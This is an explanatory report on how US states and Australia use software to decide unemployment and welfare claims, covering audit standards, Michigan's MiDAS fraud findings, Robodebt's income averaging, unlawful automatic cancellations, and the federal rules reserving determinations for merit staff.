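# Automated decisions about unemployment benefits and the level of human oversight they require

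## How is an unemployment claim decided, and where does software enter?

Unemployment insurance pays a temporary income to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. In the United States, the federal government covers most of the administrative cost and sets the general terms, while each state writes its own eligibility rules and runs the agency that applies them. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, estimate that roughly one in eight American adults received these benefits in 2020. Adjudicators, the agency employees who decide whether applicants qualify, do much of the work by hand. But agencies also use software to flag suspected fraud, answer applicants' questions, clear stalled claims and draft rulings, and in some cases the software makes the decision. Whether that is wise depends largely on the decision, because some parts of a claim require only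 arithmetic and others require judging what a reasonable person would have done.

### One claim, from filing to appeal

A hypothetical warehouse clerk in California earns $25 an hour. Her employer transfers her to a job that pays $21, a 16% cut. She quits and files an unemployment claim, becoming a claimant.

The agency first checks whether the claimant earned enough in the base period, a set stretch of months before the claim. It adds up the wages on record and compares them with a threshold in state law. The result is a determination, the agency's formal decision on a claim or on one issue within it. Although this check is only arithmetic, an unsuitable program can get it wrong. When Ho and colleagues told Indiana's chatbot that they had earned $7,000 in the base period, $3,000 of it in one quarter, it wrongly replied that they met the first two requirements.

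The next question is why the claimant left the job. Quitting without good cause disqualifies a claimant in every state, but the U.S. Department of Labor notes that states define good cause differently. Under the California Employment Development Department's guide for adjudicators, *Voluntary Quit VQ 500*, a pay cut of 20% or more on a transfer or demotion is good cause by itself. For a smaller cut, the adjudicator considers all the circumstances, including the claimant's prospects of other work at similar pay, the skills the two jobs require and, where relevant, commuting costs, seniority and chances of promotion. The state's appeals board found good cause in a cut of 20.96%. It found none when a laboratory associate turned down a repair job at about 11% less, knowing he had no other work in prospect, or when an electrician's helper refused a labourer's job at 10.5% less. The clerk's 16%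 cut falls between those cases, so none of them settles her claim.

Other states have set numerical thresholds, which remove the need to weigh the circumstances but still require someone to find the facts. The Washington Administrative Code sets the threshold at a 25% reduction, so the clerk would not qualify on this ground. Applying that rule means establishing her "usual" pay (temporary raises do not count, while earlier cuts since the start of the base period do) and whether the employer caused the reduction. Under the Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 471-030-0038*, the size of the cut does not matter. A worker who quits over reduced pay lacks good cause unless the new rate is at least 10% below the median. At $21, the clerk would meet that requirement if the median were $23.50 but not if it were $23.

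The agency gathers the facts by questioning the claimant and the employer, a step called fact-finding. It notifies the employer of the claim and asks why the worker left. The clerk's employer might reply that the transfer was temporary, or that she had agreed to the lower rate. The U.S. Department of Labor's handbook for auditing determinations lists what an adjudicator should learn about anyone who quits: why the person left on that particular day, what the working conditions were, and what the person did to fix the problem before leaving. In the clerk's case, the adjudicator would ask whether she tried to keep her old rate and, if not, whether she had grounds to think that asking was futile. If the employer misses the deadline, the agency must make a second request, allowing at least two business days for a reply if it does so by telephone or electronically. Even if the employer answers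 "no protest," the agency must still find out what happened. The California Employment Development Department also asks, among other things, why the wage was reduced and whether the lower wage was still in line with local pay for similar work.

The adjudicator then issues a written determination that gives the main facts, the reasoning, the relevant section of law and how to appeal. The California Employment Development Department keeps stock wording for common results, including for a "substantial" reduction in wages, so a program could assemble the letter once somebody has decided the cut was substantial. An undisputed claim takes two to three weeks from filing to first payment, and fact-finding alone can take weeks.

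If the clerk wins, she must still show every week that she is able to work, available for work and looking for it. Some states let software decide these continuing issues from the claimant's own answers, without an adjudicator. The U.S. Department of Labor accepts this only where the facts lead to one conclusion. The system must warn the claimant when an answer puts her benefits at risk and let her correct it, and an adjudicator must step in when the facts could support more than one conclusion. Such a system must be able to defer, which means declining to decide when facts are missing and passing the case on for fact-finding.

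These weekly issues make up most of the volume. The State of Oregon's *Nonmonetary Determinations Activity* (2026) lists 3,215 determinations in the last quarter of 2025 about people who quit, including 2,507 denials. It lists 40,071 determinations in the same quarter on issues other than the separation from work, mostly reporting requirements and availability, including 38,544 denials. That 96% denial rate is not by itself evidence of error, since an issue arises only when something potentially disqualifying turns up. But if a state with Oregon's mix automated its most routine determinations, it would mostly be automating denials.

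The agency may review a claim after paying it. If the clerk takes part-time work and under-reports her wages, software can detect the mismatch with employers' records and calculate the overpayment, meaning benefit paid to someone who was not entitled to it, which the agency may reclaim. Whether she faces a penalty depends on her state of mind, that is, whether she lied or misread the form. Ho and colleagues recount that Michigan's automated system went badly wrong in its fraud findings.

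Either side can appeal, which leads to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Mass Legal Services' *BOR-105488* records a Massachusetts case close to the clerk's. A worker quit after the employer abolished a night-shift supplement, cutting the worker's pay by 20%. The first ruling on appeal went against the worker, but the state's review board reversed it. Trained officials can disagree about the same pay cut, which can make it hard to say whether software has decided such a case correctly.

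The process described so far applies to contributory insurance, where a record of insured earnings creates the entitlement. Many other countries also pay unemployment assistance, which is means-tested on the claimant's household. The facts that are difficult to establish are then income, savings and who lives with whom, all of which can change from month to month. The OECD working paper *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance* suggests that AI could speed up such benefits and reach people who never claim them, but could also produce systematically biased assessments. Many unemployed Americans don't claim insurance either. Only a quarter applied in 2022, and Ho and colleagues report that most of the others thought they were ineligible.

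### The software and the person

The programs in use fall into three broad kinds. In a rule-based system, a programmer writes out each condition and its result. Many states use bots of this kind for clerical work, such as reading an employer's reply and entering the reason for separation in the benefits system. A statistical model finds patterns in past cases and produces a score. Wisconsin, facing a backlog of 770,000 claims, worked with Google to train one on claims that adjudicators had already decided. The model scored claims on hold by how likely they were to merit approval, then either lifted the hold or left the claim for staff. A language model reads and writes ordinary text. Nevada has hired Google to build a tool that reviews hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends a decision on the appeal.

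Given the clerk's file, a fixed-rule program would compute 16%, determine that it is below California's 20% threshold, and could go no further. A statistical model would give her a probability based on how adjudicators treated similar people, including any mistakes they made. Zeichner, Perez and colleagues, who are building a prototype for the Labor Department with data from Colorado, guard against this by training only on high-quality past determinations. A language model could read her statement alongside her employer's letter and produce an argument for a result, but it may state a wrong threshold as fluently as a right one, as Indiana's chatbot did.

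How much any of this matters to the clerk depends on what the agency lets the output do. There are four basic arrangements:

- Software decides alone. The result is an automated determination, one that takes effect without a person having examined the case. Weekly availability decisions work this way in some states.
- Software decides, and a person looks if someone asks. Many states already have a procedure that would serve, the redetermination, in which staff re-examine all the evidence after a protest and before any appeal. The claimant has to notice the error and object in time.
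- Software recommends, and a person signs. Nevada's appeals tool belongs here. The signature amounts to human review only if the person who signs has the authority, the information and the time to change the outcome.
- Software only gathers or organises facts, and a person decides. Zeichner and Perez's prototype does this by sorting claims that need more fact-finding from those that do not. The Century Foundation describes an assistant that would build a timeline, flag conflicting information and cite the relevant law.

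Any kind of software can be used in any of these arrangements, and one system can fit two of them. Wisconsin's model, for example, released some payments on its own and only sorted the remaining claims. Federal rules complicate the choice of arrangement by reserving certain benefit decisions for merit staff, who are state employees with civil service protection.

*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a finer scale of nine uses, from simple process automation and text recognition to full "auto-adjudication", and argues that scrutiny should rise with the system's autonomy. It points out that heavy safeguards on a tool that checks forms for blanks would use money and time that claimants need the agency to spend elsewhere. That seems right, but a system's autonomy is an imperfect guide to its influence on a decision. Suppose a program summarises the clerk's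 interview and leaves out that she asked to keep her old rate. The omission could lead to a wrong denial just as a bad recommendation could, and because a summary does not look like a decision, the adjudicator has less reason to check it for mistakes.

### How the federal government scores the states

Software enters a system that already has official performance measures. To receive federal administrative funding, a state must use methods "reasonably calculated to insure full payment of unemployment compensation when due". The Labor Department checks this by measuring how quickly states pay and by auditing their determinations.

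A state should make 87% of first payments on time. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Performance Report*, a payment is on time if the state makes it within 14 days of the end of the first week for which the claimant can be paid, or within 21 days if the state has no unpaid waiting week. States should also decide 80% of issues, such as the clerk's reason for quitting, within 21 days of detecting them.

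To check the quality of its determinations, each state draws a random sample every quarter, with at least 100 determinations in a large state and at least 60 in a small one. Half concern separations from work and half concern other issues. Two reviewers score each case independently, and a third steps in if their scores differ.

| What reviewers score | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from the claimant | 15 | 10 | 0 |
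| Information from the employer | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Information from others | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Law and policy correctly applied | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| The written determination | 10 | 5 | 0 |

A determination passes at 95 points, and 75% of those in the sample should pass. If the adjudicator denies the clerk's claim without asking what she did to save her job, the score for claimant information drops to 10. The scoring rules then don't allow full marks for applying the law, since nobody can tell whether the law was correctly applied to incomplete facts, and that score drops to 30. The total is 80, so the determination fails even if the denial was correct. A determination whose notice omits the section of law loses only five points and can pass.

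Reviewers also give full credit for a missing fact if the adjudicator made a reasonable attempt to get it. A determination can therefore score 100 and still be wrong about what happened, for example because the employer never called back. The score measures whether the agency did its work properly, so it is only an indirect measure of accuracy. A separate audit measures accuracy more directly. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, state investigators take weekly samples of paid and denied claims and check whether each payment or denial was proper.

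The samples are also small. If a large state's true pass rate were exactly 75%, its quarterly results would still range from about 66% to 84% by chance. A fault that affected one claim in a thousand would usually not appear in the sample.

States had trouble meeting the standard long before AI entered the discussion. Ho and colleagues calculate that states met it 52% of the time from 2010 to 2019, counting a state as successful only if both halves of its sample reached 75%. New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania met it less than 5% of the time. States face few consequences for missing it. A state files a corrective action plan for each deficiency (874 plans in 2022), and the only stronger sanction, cutting off all administrative funding, appears never to have been used.

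### The pandemic backlog and its aftermath

In the spring of 2020, new claims rose from about 220,000 a week to more than 6 million, at a time when state staffing was, according to Zeichner and colleagues, at its lowest in decades. Minnesota's agency had about 1,500 staff but needed about 4,000 under the federal funding formula. Agencies could not meet the demand by hiring, because official training for a new adjudicator takes six to eight weeks and experienced staff have to stop deciding claims to give it.

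The average share of first payments that states made within three weeks fell from roughly 90% to nearly 50%, and did not return above 80% until 2023. (Martin and colleagues give a fall from 97% to below 60%, using the national total instead of an average of states.) At the same time, the share of determinations that passed the quality audit fell from over 80% to below 60%. Around 250,000 people waited more than seventy days for a first payment. States also paid many fraudulent claims, which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, estimated cost $100 billion to $135 billion.

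Some states are still slow to pay. New York paid 64% of eligible people on time in the first half of 2025 (Rock, 2025, *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’*). CommonWealth Beacon found that Massachusetts sent only 49% of first payments within 35 days in October 2025, but nearly 74% in December. The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *Division of Employment Security First Unemployment Benefit Payment Follow-Up* counted 31,366 late first payments, worth about $12.2 million, out of 111,413 between July 2024 and November 2025.

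That comes to roughly $390 a payment, which matters to a claimant who has lost a wage and still owes rent while the agency finishes its fact-finding. Some claimants in North Carolina waited months. A wrongful denial (a refusal, suspension or fraud finding against someone entitled to the benefit) can cost the claimant all of it. Even if she appeals and wins, she goes without the money in the meantime. The federal phrase "full payment … when due" covers both delay and wrongful denial, but the timeliness score covers only delay. It counts first payments that a state has made, so wrongly denying a claimant who never appeals does not lower it.

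An agency can easily reduce either errors or delays by increasing the other. If it paid or refused the clerk on the day she filed, without calling her employer, it would be wrong more often. If it had a second adjudicator check every file, thousands of entitled people would wait longer for their money, given the staff it has now.

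## What happened when software acted without effective human review?

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could flag a claimant for fraud, rule that she had committed it, fine her and collect the money before anyone at the agency had examined her case. It worked this way until August 2015. The fullest account from the lawsuits over MiDAS is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan on a suit by five claimants. The judge described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, that branched according to the answer at each step. The agency wrote the rules, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded them.

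### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

MiDAS searched claimants' records for discrepancies, mainly between the wages employers had paid and the benefits claimants had received. An agency employee could also open a case, for example after an employer protested that a worker had quit.

Comparing wages with benefits is hard because employers often gave the agency only a total for the quarter, while claimants qualify for benefits week by week. The agency divided the quarter's wages evenly among its weeks, a method called "income spreading". Suppose a clerk earns $1,000 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports $5,000. Spread over thirteen weeks, that is about $385 a week, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each of the eight weeks for which she truthfully reported no wages.

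Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. She cited the identical figures as evidence that the agency had spread her income evenly across those weeks. The agency demanded that she repay $362 for each of the thirteen weeks, a total of $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. A consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended spreading income only when the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible figures.

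After flagging a discrepancy, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire by post or through her online account. She had fourteen days to answer on paper or ten online. Unlike the agency's older form, the questionnaire did not give facts about the allegation or warn that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. It asked multiple-choice questions whose answers the software could process.

If a claimant missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same result, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. Fraud depends on intent, but MiDAS was not programmed to assess it.

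MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. The claimant then received a notice explaining why the agency thought it had overpaid her, a second notice, with the same title and form number, accusing her of deception, and a bill for the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment with interest and then had the state and federal tax authorities hand over her refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

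Many claimants had stopped drawing benefits months or years before the questionnaire arrived. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014. She did not answer it, and a year later the system found on that basis that she had committed fraud. The bill was $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She later admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire and notices went to her old address. Between May 2014 and July 2016, the agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

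Responding to the agency did not always protect claimants. Hyon Pak had answered three questionnaires by hand in 2012, before MiDAS existed. In December 2014 an employee typed his old answers into the new system, which closed his cases with decisions against him about four hours later. Grant Bauserman, whose case appears in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), protested a $19,910 bill before the deadline. The agency seized his tax refund anyway in June 2015. When it eventually reviewed the information he had sent, it concluded that he had been eligible for benefits and had concealed nothing, and it returned the money.

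MiDAS often accused people without the information it needed because some data never reached the software. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes agency records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system.

### What the published error rates count

Ho and colleagues repeat the best-known summary of the affair, that MiDAS accused nearly 40,000 people of fraud with an error rate of 93%. Both figures have a real source, but they describe different sets of cases.

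The 93% comes from a first round of checks in 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. The claim that Michigan falsely accused over 20,000 people also appears to come from this count, although 20,965 is a number of cases, and one person could have several. The figure of 40,000 people comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which put the whole review at roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. The state had not yet checked most of those cases when the 93% figure came out.

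Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives an error rate of 92%, because a state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than people who don't, so this rate can't be applied to everyone accused.

The final review came in August 2017. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers every unappealed fraud penalty from the period and separates the findings that software made alone from those that also went to an investigator.

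| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

These figures are the best available and imply about 44,000 reversals, which matches the count in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). By then, the number of people accused had grown to 49,910, including some whose 4,955 cases had gone through appeals. If the first 22,427 cases were all fully automated, as the agency's description suggests, the error rate among the remaining automated cases was about 74%.

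The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not owed but had not intended to commit fraud. These claimants owed the overpayment, but the agency had also charged them a penalty of up to four times that amount for fraud it could not prove. By her own account, Mendyk was in this position. She conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but maintained that it was a mistake.

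### Would a reviewer have caught the errors?

The error rate in the table was 85% without human involvement and 44% with it, but some of that difference may reflect which cases the agency sent to investigators, since it did not choose them at random. If it referred cases with stronger evidence, their error rate would have been lower even if the investigators had done nothing.

A 44% error rate is also very high for decisions in which a person took part. One reason is that staff applied the same logic trees as the software, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud. In the case of Michelle Davison, another of the five claimants, employees' names appear in the log beside every entry but one. Her questionnaire went to an old address. When she phoned the agency with her new address, nobody sent the form again, and the agency found fraud. She won on appeal in 2017.

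The agency also did not always know whether a person had decided a case. One of its witnesses testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk. But the log showed the word "batch", which marks an automatic step, beside each change of status. The changes came within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency's reasons for reversing cases give a better idea of what a reviewer would have needed. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had overturned 6,872 findings that involved staff:

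- In 72% of them, the original finding rested on averaged quarterly wages. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures.
- In 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something new.
- In 7.5%, the relevant information was already on file but had arrived after the decision.
- In 5%, there had been no overpayment, so there could be no fraud.

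An attentive reviewer could have found the last group from the file alone. The file also showed the averaged wages, but a reviewer who noticed them would have needed permission to reject the agency's method and time to get weekly records from an employer. For the 15%, a reviewer would have had to talk to the claimant. A reviewer who only checked that the software had followed its rules would have approved nearly all of these findings.

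CSG advised the agency to have MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review. Under its plan, an examiner who agreed with the software could finish the case, but one who disagreed would have had to send it to a manager for approval. This would have encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalty too harsh, but given the later reversal rates, that reluctance was a safeguard.

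According to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Stephen Geskey, the agency's policy director, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that the agency did not follow his advice. In August 2015, after staff reported that the system was finding fraud too often, the agency's director ordered the automatic decisions switched off. The next month, the U.S. Department of Labor told her that an automated system is not allowed to make a fraud determination. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules.

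The state said that a person now reviewed every fraud flag, but Michigan Public (2016) quoted John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, as saying that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer has identified. Because of the word "solely", such a law might have allowed many of the 22,589 findings that an investigator handled, even though the agency reversed 44% of those 22,589 findings.

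MiDAS failed because its rules, data and notices were flawed and its decisions lacked review. The rules did the most damage because they caused errors by staff as well as by the software.

### What the courts decided, and what they left open

An early federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement that suspended collections and required the agency to review the automated fraud findings. Two later cases were about whether anyone had to pay for the harm.

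Bauserman sued the agency under Michigan's constitution in September 2015. The agency argued that the courts could not award damages for a constitutional violation and that its own appeals process was an adequate remedy. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected both arguments, four to three. It held that people can claim damages from the state when it takes their property without fair procedure, unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch of government or that branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Two dissenting judges objected that only the legislature may create such a right to damages. The third objected that nobody had asked the court to replace its earlier test, under which she would have refused damages.

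At that stage the court had to assume that Bauserman's allegations were true. It did not decide whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights, or whether an agency may let software decide a fraud case. The state then settled for $20 million, so no trial answered those questions. (The settlement is separate from the $20.8 million that the agency refunded after its own review.)

The federal case started better for the claimants. In 2019 the appeals court allowed it to proceed, holding that any reasonable official would have known that taking benefits, wages and tax refunds without prior notice or a hearing was unlawful, even when a computer prompted it. The contractors argued that employees had handled most of the claimants' cases, but in 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that the claimants had still suffered an injury even if staff had taken part at every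 step, because the logic trees determined the result either way. In 2021 it found that the questionnaires had not given people proper notice that they were accused of fraud.

The appeals court ended the claims against the last two officials in 2023, in a ruling reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. By then, the trial court had refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, and only four of them remained. Evidence had shown that none of the four lost benefits they were receiving at the time. The agency had accused them after their benefits ended, sent notices with a right to appeal, and collected the money months or years later. Officials are immune from damages unless existing law clearly forbids what they did, and earlier decisions about cutting off current payments did not clearly cover this situation.

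The judges said they were not deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional, and the claim about automatic decision-making was not before them. After eight years of litigation in two court systems, no court had ruled on whether software may find a claimant guilty of fraud under the constitutional test for fair procedure. The U.S. Department of Labor made the clearest statement against allowing this.

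### California's stopped payments

Unlike Michigan's software errors, which created debts, California's cut off people's income. Around the turn of 2021, when pandemic fraud was at its height, the state's Employment Development Department stopped paying 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had marked as suspect. Claimants had to prove their identity before payments could resume. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate.

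The flag was therefore wrong at least 55% of the time. The true share may be higher, since some entitled people probably gave up or never managed to prove their identity. Software that is right up to 45% of the time can be useful for choosing which claims to examine. The harm came from the rule that stopped payment when a claim was flagged and left the claimant to get it restarted.

A reviewer could have cleared some of these claims from records the state already held and asked for documents in the rest. But at fifteen minutes each, 1.1 million claims would have taken 275,000 hours, or about 145 people working full-time for a year. Requiring a review of every flag before payment resumed would have left hundreds of thousands of entitled people waiting. Continuing to pay until someone had examined the claim would have protected them, but the agency would have paid more fraudulent claims in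 the meantime. However careful its reviewers were, the agency had to choose between these risks when it decided what a flag would trigger.

### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made the same mistake as Michigan's income spreading, over a longer period. It compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people had declared while on benefits. If the two did not match, the government asked the person to explain. When it received no answer, or no payslips, it divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

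Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses his job, and spends the second half on benefits with no earnings. His income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that a simplified benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. He correctly declares no income in his thirteen fortnights on benefits and receives A$7,800. On the averaged figures, he should have received only A$150 a fortnight, or A$1,950. The scheme would therefore bill him for A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

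Averaging a person's annual income gives the right figure if they earned the same amount all year. But most people claim benefits when they are earning least, so their average for the year tends to exceed what they earned while claiming. The errors therefore mostly produced debts that people did not owe.

The tax data were accurate as yearly totals. The fault lay in averaging them and making former claimants disprove the result, sometimes with payslips several years old. A reviewer could have caught the error in the example by asking when the man had stopped work. Before the scheme, staff usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and obtained records from employers. A human check at the end of the automated process would have helped much less if the reviewer also had to accept the average as proof.

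In 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, with the government's agreement, and in 2020 the government announced refunds on about 470,000 debts. A royal commission later examined the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes the commission's conclusion that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

### A law changed, and the software did not

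The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies, was writing about a newer system, the Targeted Compliance Framework. Since 2018, it has penalised job seekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. They can receive a demerit for each task they miss without a valid reason. After five demerits and two reviews of whether they can meet the requirements, they enter a "penalty zone". There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, the government cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again. Many of these people are already below the poverty line.

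Until April 2022, the law required a person's income support to be cancelled if an official was satisfied that they had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the rule so that officials had to consider the person's circumstances and decide whether cancelling was appropriate. The department had developed the amendment itself but did not update its computer system, which went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded the failure. As a result, 964 people lost their income support unlawfully.

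Officers took part in these decisions by checking whether the job seeker had an excuse, which was the right question under the old law. The Ombudsman, quoted by Information Age, found that the software left no place for the decision introduced by the new law and that the officers "did not embark upon that discretionary consideration" either. The data may have been correct in every case, but the rule was outdated. The officers could have caught this only if somebody had told them that the law had changed and given them a way to stop the cancellation.

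Quality checks also missed the error. A check that compares decisions with the agency's procedures will pass a decision that follows an unlawful procedure. To find the error, a tester would have had to start from the statute and try a case that the old and new rules treat differently, such as a homeless job seeker with no accepted excuse but strong grounds for leniency. Under the new rule, an official must be able to leave her payment in place, but in the actual system, recording her failure was enough to cancel it.

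The department was also slow to act once it suspected a problem. *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department had draft advice about the legal risk in March 2024 but did not pause these cancellations until July. Another 45 people then lost their payments automatically under a different section of the law, bringing the total to 1,009. The department did not pause those cancellations until September. It had also failed to adopt a framework of digital protections that the same legislation required.

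In December 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined the private employment companies that set most job seekers' tasks and make some of the decisions. According to ACOSS's *Employment services are failing and need radical overhaul* (2025), a summary by Australia's main welfare lobby, more than half of the companies' recommendations for financial penalties were not upheld in later checks. The companies had also failed to record people's circumstances properly, which led to wrongful suspensions and cancellations. People made the original mistakes in these cases, and later review caught many of them, but a reviewer who relies on the file cannot consider an illness or eviction that nobody recorded.

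In DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the department accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, and in October 2026 it resumed the cancellations. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that the department promised to change the software and improve guidance and training. Welfare groups had urged the government to abandon the plan because they thought the legal problems were unresolved, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). The restored powers could lead to many cancellations. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, puts the number made under them at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause, though this figure apparently covers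 more grounds for cancellation than the Ombudsman examined. If almost no job seekers who reach the point of cancellation keep their payments, officials are probably still approving whatever the system proposes instead of using their discretion.

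## What human involvement does United States law require?

Federal guidance requires a state employee to decide whether a claimant committed fraud or received an overpayment, and a person must also decide any claim with disputed facts. Two Labor Department documents conflict on simpler decisions, such as refusing a week's benefit because the claimant did not look for work. They conflict partly because the rule behind them dates from the 1930s, when Congress wanted to control whom the states hired and was not considering automated decisions.

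### Why states must use merit staff

The Social Security Act of 1935 set up unemployment insurance as a federal-state partnership but let the states choose their own staff. Ho and colleagues report that in 1936 only four states (California, Massachusetts, New York and Wisconsin) required civil service appointments in their unemployment agencies. Reports soon emerged of claimants waiting weeks for payment, and critics blamed the practice of giving agency jobs to political supporters. In 1939 President Roosevelt told Congress that "incompetent and politically dominated personnel" had done harm in some states. Congress then made merit-based staffing a condition of federal funding.

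Congress put the merit-staffing condition in the same clause that requires states to use methods likely to ensure full payment when due, which makes merit staffing one of the means of paying people correctly and on time. Under current federal standards, states must hire and promote by ability and protect employees from pressure to serve a political party. An adjudicator with this protection can find for a claimant even if her superiors would prefer to pay fewer claims. Software offers no such protection, because whoever sets its rules, who may work for a contractor, can change every decision it makes.

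In 2000, the U.S. Department of Labor issued a letter in response to many inquiries about outsourcing. The letter used a test from federal contracting policy, under which government employees must perform "inherently governmental" activities and contractors may do much of the rest. An activity is usually inherently governmental if it involves substantial discretion and, for example, significantly affects someone's property. But as Ho and colleagues point out, federal policy also treated data processing as a commercial service that agencies should normally buy. A program that decides claims falls under both rules, because a contractor is supposed to supply the technology that makes a determination reserved for civil servants.

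### The 2021 letter and the 2012 handbook

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2* (2021) reserves four activities for merit staff:

1. Advising a claimant about her eligibility in her own circumstances, or an employer about its tax liability.
2. Analysing facts in order to determine eligibility or tax liability.
3. Making the determination.
4. Directly supervising the people who do any of these things.

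The department issued the letter in January 2021, two months before a pandemic exemption from the merit rules expired. Most of the letter covers the work that states may give to contractors. A contractor may read out a set questionnaire and record the answers, enter data from paper forms, or tell a claimant whether her claim is still pending. If the warehouse clerk asked whether a 16% pay cut was a good enough reason to quit, the contractor would have to refer her to a merit employee. Ho and colleagues infer that a chatbot breaks the rule if it answers such a question, and that an AI tool may break it by analysing a case for an adjudicator.

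The letter prohibits states from using automated systems to determine fraud or overpayment and requires merit staff to make those determinations. It refers to guidance from October 2015, soon after Michigan switched off its automatic fraud decisions. A later set of questions and answers on that guidance, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights*, also addresses the arithmetic behind many of Michigan's errors. States generally may not spread a quarter's wages across the weeks in that quarter unless they have enough information to assign the wages correctly. Claimants need this rule as well as staff review, because Michigan's staff relied on averaged wages when they took part in fraud findings.

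The U.S. Department of Labor's 2012 handbook for auditing determinations is more permissive. It accepts automated decisions on limited issues, such as availability and work search, if the facts lead to only one conclusion. The case file must show that the system warned the claimant and let her change her answer. Without that proof, the determination can't get full marks for claimant information and so fails the audit. The handbook's 2005 edition already included guidelines for scoring fully automated determinations.

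The two documents can be read as consistent. The contracting policy quoted in the 2021 letter reserves a decision for government employees when it requires choosing between two or more courses of action and existing rules do not already narrow the choice. If the facts allow only one conclusion, software that reaches it is not exercising discretion. Ho and colleagues think the handbook's wording derives from this policy. The letter also has a separate ban for fraud and overpayment, which would be unnecessary if it already banned every automated determination.

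However, the letter's wording goes against this reading. It reserves all eligibility determinations for merit staff, with no exception for easy ones. Its list of work that states may contract out includes automated data processing only if it does not affect eligibility decisions. A cautious state lawyer would probably advise following the letter, which is stricter and more recent.

### Three claims under the two documents

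The conflict matters more for some claims than for others. For missed work-search reports, the table separates claimants who admit they did not look for work from those who send no answer, because their positions differ.

| Claim | 2012 handbook | 2021 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed layoff | No separation issue to decide | Merit staff determine eligibility |
| Claimant reports no work search | Software may deny, on conditions | Merit staff decide |
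| Claimant sends no report | Conditions for automation not met | Contractor may record it; merit staff decide |
| Disputed dismissal | Adjudicator decides | Merit staff decide |

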